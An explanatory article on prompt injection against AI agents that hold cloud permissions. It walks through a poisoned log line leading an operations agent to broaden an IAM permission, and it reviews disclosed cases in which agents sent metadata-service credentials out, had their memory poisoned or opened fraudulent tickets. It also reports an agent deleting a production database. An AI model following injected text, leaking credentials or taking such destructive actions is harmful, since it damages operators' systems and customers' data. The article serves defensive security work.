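# Prompt injection against AI agents that call cloud APIs

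## What is prompt injection, and why does it matter for an agent with cloud permissions?

Prompt injection is a security weakness in which a large language model follows text from an untrusted party as if the developer or the user had written it. In a chatbot, the usual result is a strange or misleading answer. The risk is greater when the model runs as an agent, calling tools and reading their results in a loop. It is greater still when one of those tools is a cloud API, the interface through which programs create, read, change and delete resources on a cloud platform. Such an agent can delete a database or copy customers' files under an identity that the platform accepts as genuine.

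The weakness comes from how the loop handles text, and the damage comes from how the cloud platform handles requests.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer lists the available operations and the form their inputs must take. The model then writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names an operation and its arguments. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation. A tool call might fetch a web page, search a folder, or ask a cloud platform to shut down a server.

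*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from a system message, tool definitions, the developer's instructions and the user's request. It converts all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model generates more tokens from that sequence, and the software converts them back into text. If the text is a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, which may happen only after hundreds of calls.

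In this design, each new prompt begins with the full text of the previous one. The prompt at step 30 therefore still includes what a tool returned at step 3, unless the software has replaced the conversation with a shorter version to save space.

Labels in the prompt give the model some information about where a passage came from. In Codex, every item of the initial prompt has a role, which Bolin explains indicates how much weight the content should have. The roles run in decreasing priority from system through developer and user to assistant. Anthropic's interface returns a tool's output inside a message with the role "user", in a block of its own type. But the labels only influence the model's next output, and nothing in the loop prevents a low-priority passage from shaping a tool call. The loop would be useless if something did, because an agent fetches a log file so that the contents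 can affect what it does next.

Suppose an operations team asks an agent why a web service failed overnight. The model writes a tool call to fetch the service's logs, reads them, does the same for the server's configuration, and then proposes or makes a change. Now suppose one line in the logs contains an outsider's instruction to do something else with the same tools. The model receives that line in the same token sequence as the team's question. If the model follows the instruction, the resulting tool call is well-formed, like the earlier ones, so the software that carries out tool calls has no way to detect that an outsider prompted it.

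### How the cloud platform decides whether to honour a request

A second piece of ordinary software, the platform's access control, then checks the tool call. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the source of most examples here, this is Identity and Access Management (IAM). According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request must first carry credentials that tie it to a principal, which is a person, an application or a role that the account trusts. IAM then looks up the policies that apply to that principal. It refuses every request by default. An explicit permission in a policy overrides the default, and an explicit prohibition in any policy overrides every permission. Large organisations often add account-wide limits, and a request must pass all of those too.

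A role is an identity with permissions but no permanent owner. An agent on a cloud platform normally runs under one, called its execution role. The role has temporary credentials instead of a password, and these are keys that let anyone holding them act as the role. They last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, and the platform stops recognising them after they expire.

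The machine running the agent gets these keys from a metadata service, an internal service that gives a cloud workload its own credentials on request. This spares developers from storing long-lived keys in their code, which was a common source of leaks. However, *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a page about AWS's service for hosting agents, warns that any code or actor inside the virtual machine can obtain the execution role's credentials this way. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* repeats the warning and adds that each user session gets its own small virtual machine. That isolation keeps customers' sessions apart but doesn't separate the agent from its own credentials. On Google Cloud, a metadata server similarly gives a workload an access token, which by default has every scope that the operator has set for the machine's service account.

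An agent that follows an injected instruction can make a damaging API call itself. If it has a tool that can reach the metadata service, it can also send the keys to someone outside, who can use them until they expire.

The access check can stop a request that the agent should never have made only if a policy already forbids that request for everyone acting under the role. AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* lists the information a policy can use: the principal, the action, the resource, and conditions such as the time, the network address and whether the caller used multi-factor authentication. When a program uploads a file, a policy can check which encryption method the request specifies, but not what the file contains. AWS also gives the example of a firewall rule that opens remote login to the entire internet. A policy can stop a principal from adding any firewall rules, but it can't block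 only that one, because IAM doesn't receive the rule's addresses and port numbers.

The platform also has no field for the reason behind a request. It checks who is asking and for what. This was tolerable for forty years of ordinary software because the reasons for a program's requests were fixed in its code, which an administrator could read before granting the role. With an agent, those reasons form at run time from whatever text the model has read.

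### From a translation trick to indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That September, Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with OpenAI's GPT-3 model, posted examples in which he asked the model to translate a text into French, and the text contained an instruction to output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and told it to ignore them.

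The next day the software developer Simon Willison named the trick "prompt injection", although a Twitter user had already used the phrase in May 2022. That same month, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, traced it to the way developers were building products at the time, by appending the customer's input to an instruction and sending both to the model as one string. Within days, strangers publicly demonstrated the attack on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which answered any mention of remote work. They got it to recite its own instructions and announce that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

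These were all cases of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the text into the system. The harm falls mostly on the developer, whose product misbehaves in public or reveals its prompt. Direct injection overlaps with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its maker's safety rules. But prompt injection targets an application built on the model, by making the model mistake an outsider's text for the developer's instructions, and the resulting action may be one that the model properly performs every day.

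Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied attacks carried out by someone other than the user. Companies had begun to connect models to search engines, email and other sources, so an attacker could leave text where a model was likely to find it, without accessing the system directly. They called this indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's search assistant, Bing Chat, could read the web page a user had open, and they showed that text on the page that was invisible to the user could steer it. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4.

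Greshake and colleagues compared prompt injection with older kinds of attack, and this comparison is the important part of their paper for cloud agents. They argued that when a model processes retrieved text, the effect resembles running a program from an unknown source, and that the program can control "how and if other APIs are called". They called language models "vulnerable gatekeepers" to the systems behind them. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to give the model a goal, since it could sometimes work out the steps itself. This observation was qualitative, and the paper contains demonstrations, not success rates. Its remarks on intrusion into infrastructure were partly a forecast about automated systems that would run with little oversight, and an agent with an execution role is one of these systems.

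Indirect injection matters most here. An operator can restrict who talks to an agent, but it is much harder to restrict who has contributed text to the logs, support tickets and web pages the agent reads.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL instead of a username and make the database run it, perhaps deleting a table. SQL injection and Goodside's trick both work because the program joins trusted instructions and untrusted data into one string.

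Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the username and passes the username separately, so the database treats it as a value whatever characters it contains. Willison hoped language models could likewise have one input for instructions and another for data.

Early attempts to separate instructions from untrusted text went badly. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had separate fields for "instruction" and "input", but injections through the input field still worked. Goodside proposed quoting the untrusted text according to the strict rules of a data format, much as a programmer escapes a value in SQL, but Brian Mastenbrook found an attack that still appeared to get through. Four days after coining the term, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection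 but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that an equivalent of parameterised queries was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the existing architecture of language models.

The analogy with SQL injection fails once the input reaches the model. A developer can put instructions and data in separate, labeled fields, but the model processes them as one sequence of tokens and computes its next token from all of them. A database engine has separate mechanisms for parsing commands and handling values, so it can keep the two apart.

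In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning against treating the two as the same kind of problem. Its author, the centre's technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, had noticed that colleagues with a background in web security tended to assume that prompt injection was a familiar type of problem. He grants that the two look alike. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, for example, an applicant can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and data becomes an instruction, just as in SQL injection. But the standard defences against SQL injection all enforce a distinction between data and instructions that the underlying system already makes, and inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer its instructions, or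 marking passages as data, tries to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

The architectural argument shows that a model isn't guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail. A model that only predicts tokens can still learn to predict them differently after a tool result than after a user's request. David C writes that it is "very possible" that no complete fix will come, though he expects some techniques to make attacks harder. How much harder has to be measured. A parameterised query defeats every malicious username, including the ones nobody has thought of, but models offer no such guarantee. An attacker can try endless phrasings, and a model that resists a thousand of them may still follow the next one.

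Whether prompt injection resembles SQL injection matters in practice, because a team that thinks it does will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, buy a product that resembles one, and consider the problem solved. David C recommends that the team assume some attacks will succeed and design for that. When a model's output drives tools or APIs, he writes, the harm to plan for is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. For an agent on a cloud platform, that means everything the tools and the execution role together allow. He also fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Websites adopted SQL long before most of them guarded against injection, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

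### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection to the confused deputy, an older model from computer security, instead of to SQL injection. A deputy is a program that holds authority and acts for others. It is confused when someone without that authority gets the program to use it on their behalf.

The idea comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and to let it save them, the staff had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging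 output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to its home directory, but some customers might have a legitimate reason to put a file there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to add each new one to the check. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the permission. Hardy concludes that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and "no way to keep them apart".

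For a cloud agent, the execution role corresponds to the compiler's special permission, and the cloud platform corresponds to the operating system that checked that permission and found it valid. Timing matters here too, because an agent that reads logs and writes summaries may be harmless for months, then become dangerous without any change to its code when somebody attaches a role that can change production systems.

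Cloud providers have known about confused deputies for a long time. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines the problem as an entity without permission for an action coercing a more privileged entity into performing it. That describes prompt injection well, but the standard protections address a different form of the problem. For AgentCore, AWS recommends conditions that limit which accounts and resources may assume an execution role, which stops a stranger's service from using the role. These conditions don't stop prompt injection, because the right agent is using the right role and every condition is met. AWS also advises giving the role no more privileges than the people who can invoke the agent, so that nobody gains privileges by going through it. This is sensible, but unlike Tymshare's customer, who had the right to run the compiler, an attacker who plants a malicious log line never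 invoked the agent.

A deeper difference is that Hardy's remedy relies on a separation in the compiler's code that an agent lacks. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and use one supplied by the customer for the debugging output. The customer could not supply a capability for the billing file because he did not have one. This works because the compiler writes statistics and debugging output in different parts of its code, and the programmer knows on whose behalf each write is made. An agent's tool calls all come from the model's output, which depends on everything in the prompt at once, and no line of code separates the user's instructions from those in the log line. The attacker also has more influence over an agent. Tymshare's customer could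 choose only a file name, whereas injected text can influence which operation the agent performs, on which resource, and what it does afterwards.

For this reason, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that a programmer can fix a classical confused deputy vulnerability, but an operator can only reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection.

Even so, Hardy's remedy still helps somewhat, because a capability also limits what a confused deputy can reach. David C reports a similar rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have only the powers that its owner would give a stranger. The rule is attractive because it requires no judgement from the model, but it also prevents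 some useful work. The operations team in the earlier example wanted an agent that could read logs full of outsiders' text and then repair the server. Under this rule, the agent could do either task, but not one after the other.

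## How does text in a log or ticket end up as a call to the cloud platform?

Suppose an online shop runs on a cloud platform, and its operations team has an agent that is allowed to both investigate and repair outages. One night the checkout page starts failing. By morning the shop's payment service has a much broader permission than anyone on the team meant to give it, because an outsider with no account on the platform typed something into a web form. This happened because several people had each made a fairly reasonable decision to trust something, not because anyone stole a password or found a bug in the platform.

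### From an error log to a changed permission

The outsider sends the shop a request that it can't process. Like most applications, the shop's software logs the error along with the input that caused it, so that developers can reproduce the fault. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on debugging agents through cloud logs, calls getting text into a log this way "trivially easy". It takes no cloud permissions. The shop's developers chose to include customers' input in the error message, and could instead have stored it somewhere the agent doesn't read.

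An alert then starts the agent, which analyses telemetry (the logs, measurements and request traces that a system produces about itself) and submits a solution to an engineer or to another agent that carries it out. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues describe this cycle in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*. Outsiders can influence the activation as well as the telemetry, because a burst of failing requests can set off an alert. The operations team chose which alerts start the agent and what powers it has, and could have given it read-only access whenever public traffic triggered the alert.

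When the agent searches the logs, it finds the outsider's text, which doesn't have to look like an order. Pasquini and colleagues wrote text that gives a plausible but false cause for a fault and a repair that would follow from it. They call this adversarial reward-hacking because the agent's task is to resolve the incident and the attacker offers an easy way to do so. In the shop's log, the text blames a missing permission and recommends a broader one. The developers of the agent's software let that text through whole. They could have removed it, as Pasquini and colleagues do in their defence, which relies on telemetry having a regular structure in which customers' text plays a small part. An older defence against log tampering checks that entries are well-formed, but this entry passes that check.

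Next, the model treats the recommendation either as evidence about the fault or as an instruction to carry out. In Shah's tests, Devstral 2 123B justified making a planted change by stating that the logs documented the resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the address it would have sent data to, and ran the rest. Some models make this mistake without an attacker. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, issued dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials when Shah gave it harmless logs and reports of incidents already resolved. (Shah's software intercepted the commands and classified them by simple pattern matching, which he calls brittle.) The model's maker could have trained it to be more sceptical. The agent's developers could also have told it to report faults without repairing them, an instruction that stopped nearly all the planted commands in most of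 the models Shah tested, though not in Llama.

The model now writes a tool call to broaden the permission, and ordinary software executes it. In *NetInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) separate evidence from authorisation and a model's proposal from its execution. They write that a ticket or log entry "may describe an approval, but it does not create an approval". The shop's agent has no software that enforces either separation. Its developers could have required every permission change to match an entry in the company's change-approval system, which the outsider can't edit.

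In the last step, the cloud platform checks that the execution role is allowed to change permissions, then makes the change. An administrator had granted the role this ability, probably because missing permissions cause a lot of outages and the team wanted the agent to fix them at night. Without that grant, the platform would have rejected the call even if every earlier decision had gone wrong in the same way.

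AWS sells an agent for roughly this job, AWS DevOps Agent. According to AWS, the agent's built-in tools can't change resources, except to open tickets and support cases. The attack on the shop would probably only lead that agent to make a bad recommendation. The attack might still work if an engineer followed the advice, which is why Pasquini and colleagues made their false repairs look like common, valid ones.

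AWS leaves the earlier decisions to its customers. It tells them to connect only data sources they trust and to restrict the systems that produce logs and tickets to trusted users. An online shop can't really comply, because shoppers write part of its error log whenever something fails.

### Who can write to what the agent reads

Logs are only one untrusted data channel. For any channel, it matters who can put text into it and how authoritative the text seems when the model reads it. The last column below is a judgement about how the text reads, not a measurement.

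| Channel | Who can write to it | Authority its text seems to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and telemetry | Anyone whose requests the system records | High: it looks like the system's own account of a fault |
| Tickets and pull requests | Staff and customers; on a public project, anyone with an account | High: the purpose of a ticket is to request work |
| Repositories and build output | Contributors, and the makers of any outside package the build uses | High for setup instructions, lower for build messages |
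| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can upload or share a file in the collection | Varies: high for an operating procedure, low for a stray memo |
| Web pages | Anyone | Low, unless the page looks like official documentation |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool | Very high: they reach the model alongside the developer's instructions |
| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text influenced what it saved | Very high: it looks like something the agent has already established |
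| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and indirectly anyone whose text that agent read | High: they look like a colleague's request |

An engineer who would probably be wary of a random web page might still trust the error log, even though *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". Being easy to write to and seeming authoritative are separate properties, and a channel with both is the most useful to an attacker.

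Attackers can also give planted text more authority than its channel already provides. The harder test cases from Shayoni and colleagues include false approvals, false emergencies, false updates to a runbook (a written procedure for handling a known fault) and false claims to speak for a vendor. In Shah's tests, GPT-4o ignored one blatant planted instruction in all five trials but followed another that cited an invented procedure number in all five.

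Instructions are especially difficult to separate from data in repositories. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) studies attacks through README files, which explain how to install and use software. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the README. An agent that never acted on instructions in a file couldn't do this, so it has to judge which of the README's instructions are part of the setup.

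Tool descriptions get less scrutiny than they should. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources, and some also load "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of work. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a controlled demonstration by the company Eve Security, in which a developer asked a coding agent to implement the fix in a ticket. The ticket looked harmless, but the agent loaded a small skill for handling tickets that contained an instruction to delete a table of insurance claims, and the agent followed it. Migdal recommends that teams treat skills and MCP servers like any other third-party software with access to production. This advice is sound even though the post also promotes a type of security product and a single demonstration gives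 no success rate.

Text that reaches an agent through memory or another agent's messages can lose any sign that it came from an outsider. Once the shop's agent has summarised the night's incident in its own words, no passage in the summary looks like a customer's input. AWS DevOps Agent's seemingly harmless permission to open tickets could let an outsider's text reach another agent under a trusted name.

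### What the attacker gets

In the simplest case, the agent's role doesn't change, and the agent makes calls that the role allows but for the attacker's purpose. For example, it might read a customer file and copy it to a public location. Most data theft works this way.

An outsider who steals the role's temporary keys can call the cloud platform without going through the agent. The agent's instructions, its list of tools and any approval step have no effect on those calls, so only the platform's own policies still apply.

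A permission change like the one in the shop example takes a single call but lasts until somebody notices and reverses it. The attacker still needs a way to use the new permission, perhaps through a flaw in the payment service that was nearly useless when the service had access to very little. The change may also be hard to spot, because the platform's records will show the operations agent changing a permission during an outage, which is what the team built it to do.

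Destruction requires no further step from the attacker. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* reports that a coding agent, with no attacker involved, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. An injected instruction would only have to trigger the same kind of action.

An attack that persists through the agent's memory may leave no trace on the cloud platform at first. Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes on past incidents and records that a broader permission fixed the checkout fault. It may apply the same fix during the next outage, months after the log entry has expired, and the attacker won't have to send anything new.

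### Two rules for when the danger is greatest

Operators can't remove every untrusted channel, so two widely cited rules address dangerous combinations of capabilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can get the agent to read the data and send it out. He counts loading an image or showing the user a link to click as external communication, because either can leak data. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which alone could read public issues filed by strangers, read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

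Willison thinks the combination is common because MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. A vendor can close a leak in its own product, and usually does so quickly, but it can't control which tools its customers combine.

The shop's agent reads outsiders' text and can see private configuration data. If it has no internet access and can call only the cloud API, the trifecta seems incomplete, but the agent still broadens the permission. The trifecta rule covers only data theft, so an operator who used it as a general safety test would approve an agent that could delete every database the shop owns.

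The third element, outward communication, may not actually be missing, because a cloud API can itself send data out. An agent whose role can make a storage folder public, or share a disk copy with another customer's account, can send data outside without opening a connection to the internet. Once the agent has broadened a permission, the attacker may be able to fetch the data directly. So a cloud agent can do serious harm without any outward communication, and blocking its network access may block less communication than the operator expects.

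Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases better. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] the agent can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. If it needs all three, it should not run autonomously, and a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Meta adapted the idea from a 2019 rule for developers of the Chromium browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had noted that rule's similarity to the trifecta. Under the browser rule, code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Browser developers can comply by switching to a safer language, but no injection-proof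 model is available to agent developers.

The shop's agent has all three of Meta's properties, so the rule correctly requires supervision. Removing any one of them limits what the agent can do. Without [C], the agent can diagnose the fault but can't repair it, which is close to AWS's design. Without [B], the agent has to work in an isolated copy, and the real checkout page stays broken.

Removing [A] is the hardest. Meta describes a hypothetical coding agent that can change production systems, and keeps it safe by filtering everything it reads by author. This could work for source code, where the repository records who made each change. But in the shop's log, the recorded author of the dangerous line is the shop's own software, so the filter would let the line through unless the logging system also tracked which words came from a customer.

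Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes of state, which the trifecta leaves out. He later objected, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property [B] includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

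Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule stricter for cloud agents than it first appears. If an execution role can change production, the agent has both [B] and [C], so in practice it needs supervision if it also reads text from outsiders. That is demanding for a team that wants unattended overnight repairs, and Meta accepts that background processes of this kind are difficult to fit within the rule.

Meta's rule has a gap for agents with memory, because it counts properties within a session and treats a new session with a fresh context as a clean start. An agent could read web pages in one session with no access to production, save a note, and then load that note in a later session that has access to production but supposedly reads only trusted data. Both sessions satisfy the rule unless someone counts the note as untrustworthy input. Meta's post leaves unclear whether writing to the agent's own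 memory counts as changing state, and an operator who applies the rule to an agent with memory should probably assume that it does.

### An attack in several stages

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, examine how attacks develop over time. They argue that the term "prompt injection" hides how much attacks have changed since 2022, and they propose "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. Their model has seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security analysts use to divide an intrusion into steps that defenders might interrupt. Applied to the shop, they look like this:

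1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context, here when the agent reads the log.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions would normally make it refuse. This means jailbreaking and has nothing to do with cloud permissions. The shop's attacker can skip it, because restoring a missing permission is an ordinary repair.
3. Reconnaissance: the model finds out, on the attacker's behalf, which files, tools and other agents it can reach. An agent investigating an outage does much of this anyway.
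4. Persistence: the text survives beyond the session. It may stay in a log or document that the agent might retrieve again, or in a memory that the software loads every time.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker, who can change the goal. This requires persistence and access to content on the internet.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems, for instance when the shop's agent quotes the log entry in a ticket that another agent handles.
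7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, here the changed permission.

Attackers can skip, combine or reorder the stages, and Brodt and colleagues call the model "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They applied it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Four or more stages occurred in none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. No case had more than five. Attackers relied on prompts alone for command and control in only two cases, because those who got code running on a machine generally switched to conventional malware.

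These counts are weaker evidence of a trend than they look. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the increase may partly reflect what researchers chose to try. The paper's totals also disagree slightly, since the abstract gives at least 21 cases with four or more stages and the figures by period add up to 22. More importantly, the paper defines persistence broadly. A malicious email that sits in an inbox until an assistant retrieves it counts as persistent, so EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used one email, is counted as having four stages. The shop's log entry would also count as persistent as soon as the shop writes it.

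The model is more useful for deciding what to do after an attack. Suppose the shop's team notices the broader permission and removes it. The incident may not be over, because the outsider's text may still be in the log, where the agent can read it during the next outage, and a version may be in the agent's memory or in a ticket the agent opened that night. The team has to search all of these, including the places where the agent paraphrased the outsider's recommendation.

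## What have researchers demonstrated on real cloud platforms?

The online shop is invented, but researchers have carried out most parts of that attack against commercial cloud platforms. Few demonstrations cover the whole attack, from an outsider's text to a changed cloud resource. In some, the attacker chats directly with the agent, and in others, the attacker already controls the agent at the start. Several demonstrations ran without a filter that the platform offers. It therefore matters in each case how much the injected text achieved and how much an overly broad permission or an ordinary bug had already made possible.

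### AgentCorruption

The disclosure with the widest reach concerns Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents. Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, published it on 8 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AgentCorruption* that anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its AWS credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region.

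The researchers built a simple agent with a standard tool for making web requests. They asked it in the chat to fetch its credentials from the metadata service and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. A tool for running shell commands gave the same result. Zenity placed the failure "at the platform level, not the tool level", because any tool that can send traffic out of the virtual machine can also reach the metadata service. The agent was supposed to have these credentials, but they also worked on the researchers' own computer.

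The execution role determined what the keys could access, and the default role covered all the AgentCore resources in the region. With it, the researchers listed every agent and memory store. They downloaded other agents' container images, which are packages that hold an agent's source code and anything else its developers left inside. They also called agents meant only for internal use, read other users' private conversations, and retrieved the API keys and other secrets that agents used to reach outside services. If the first agent had been given its own narrow role, the damage would have been limited to that agent.

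Stolen keys expire within hours, but changes to an agent's memory last longer. The default role let the researchers edit other agents' long-term memory. They added entries that made those agents read an attacker-controlled page before every reply and follow the instructions on it. Users would have had little reason to suspect anything, since they would still have been talking to their company's own agent.

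The researchers typed their message directly into the chat, as any member of the public could have done, and the agent followed its user's instructions. A poisoned document might have produced the same tool call, but the model would have had to follow text that its user hadn't written, and AgentCorruption provides no evidence of how readily it would do that. The memory entries are closer to indirect injection because other people's agents read them during their normal work, but by that point the researchers already had keys that let them write to the memory.

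Zenity had been in contact with AWS for more than nine months before it published. By its account, events went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
| 12 January 2026 | Zenity sends a second report, on the breadth of the default role |
| 14 February 2026 | AgentCore switches to version 2 of the metadata service, and all newly deployed agents start with it |
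| 25 February 2026 | AWS tells Zenity that it is working on the cause; the default role stays the same |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity tests again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds that the role can no longer call other agents, read private conversations or reach the secrets store, and that other permissions are narrower |

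Zenity knows only that AWS restricted the role between the last two of these dates, more than five months after the second report. AWS disputes that any of this was a vulnerability and calls it "expected and documented behavior".

The February change made the credentials harder to get, because version 2 of the metadata service requires a caller to request a session token first. A tool that can only fetch a page can't do this, but an agent that can run arbitrary code can, so the change probably does little to stop an agent with a shell tool. AWS had introduced version 2 for ordinary virtual machines in 2019, a few months after the bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had used a misconfigured web application to take credentials from a metadata service and copy data on about 100 million people. That theft involved no language model. Cornelißen regards only the first step of AgentCorruption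 as new, because it takes just a sentence in a chat, and the rest as a pattern that cloud teams have known for years.

Restricting the role matters more, because it limits what an attacker can do with stolen keys, however the attacker got them. But a customer who deployed an agent before the change may still have the old role, since execution roles belong to the customer's account.

Zenity has a commercial interest in these findings. It announced a security product for AgentCore on 2 December 2025, about three weeks before its first report to AWS (Zenity, 2025). That is a reason to discount dramatic language, but the finding about the role doesn't depend on Zenity's word, because a policy either includes a permission or doesn't, one successful use proves that the permission works, and AWS's reply disputes the label more than the facts. The chat is weaker evidence because models don't respond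 the same way every time and the researchers wrote the agent themselves. One success doesn't show how often a more carefully instructed agent would comply.

### The default role without the chat message

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, had reported much the same weakness to AWS on 17 November 2025, five weeks before Zenity's first report. It examined AgentCore's starter toolkit, a command-line program that deploys an agent and creates everything the agent needs, including its execution role. Unit 42 found that this role gave the agent access to resources across the whole account instead of only its own, and named the problem Agent God Mode.

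Unit 42's analysis begins with an agent that an attacker has already compromised, for example through prompt injection or a bug in the agent's code. Zenity later provided a concrete way to achieve that initial compromise. The rest of the attack is a permissions problem that would exist even if no model ever followed an outsider's instructions.

The permissions were also more dangerous together than they looked separately. The role could read any agent's memory, but only with the memory store's identifier, which would be hard for an attacker to guess. However, the role could also download any agent's container image, and the researchers found the identifier in a configuration file inside one. It could download images of unrelated programs in the account too. The role could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters, the isolated environments in which agents execute programs. These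 interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could act through an interpreter that had many.

AWS responded by adding a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system". SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, a commentary that dates Unit 42's article to 8 April 2026, reported no patches. The warning helps developers who read it, but a toolkit that creates a role automatically appeals most to people who would rather not think about roles.

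Torkura (2026) demonstrated attacks through the toolkit's role in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, published on 22 June 2026, the day of Zenity's second test. Torkura's company, Mitigant, also sells cloud security, but three firms finding the same excess permissions in the default role is good evidence that the role had them. Their findings don't show how many customers kept that default in production.

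Google's AI platform had a problem with a similar outcome. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, reported in July that a single edit permission was enough to plant a rogue agent there, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in its project. The attacker had to hold that permission already, so this too is mainly an access control problem. But it suggests that cloud providers have been slow to recognize that agents within one account or project need protection from each other.

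### Chatting with a group of agents

The attacker in Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* was again a chat user, but the attack hardly involved cloud permissions. The target was a sample application that AWS publishes for teaching. It runs on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service for building agents, and helps users save energy. A supervisor agent divides each request among three others, which forecast consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak load.

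The researchers first had to learn how the group of agents was organised. The supervisor had instructions not to reveal its tools or the other agents. It didn't give the agents' names, but when the researchers asked in general terms, it described what each one could do, which was enough to tell them apart. They then got the supervisor to pass a message unaltered to the solar agent. The solar agent had a tool for opening support tickets, which its developers intended only for panel faults that the agent couldn't resolve automatically. The agent used the tool to open a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker, and the tool's log showed the attacker's own text.

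The rules that failed, one about secrecy and one about when to open a ticket, were only sentences in a prompt, and no software enforced them. Access control couldn't have helped much, because the agent was allowed to open tickets and did so in the normal way. Injection was therefore mostly to blame for the harm, which was modest because a ticket is only a request. A real company would lose money only if a person or another program then paid the refund.

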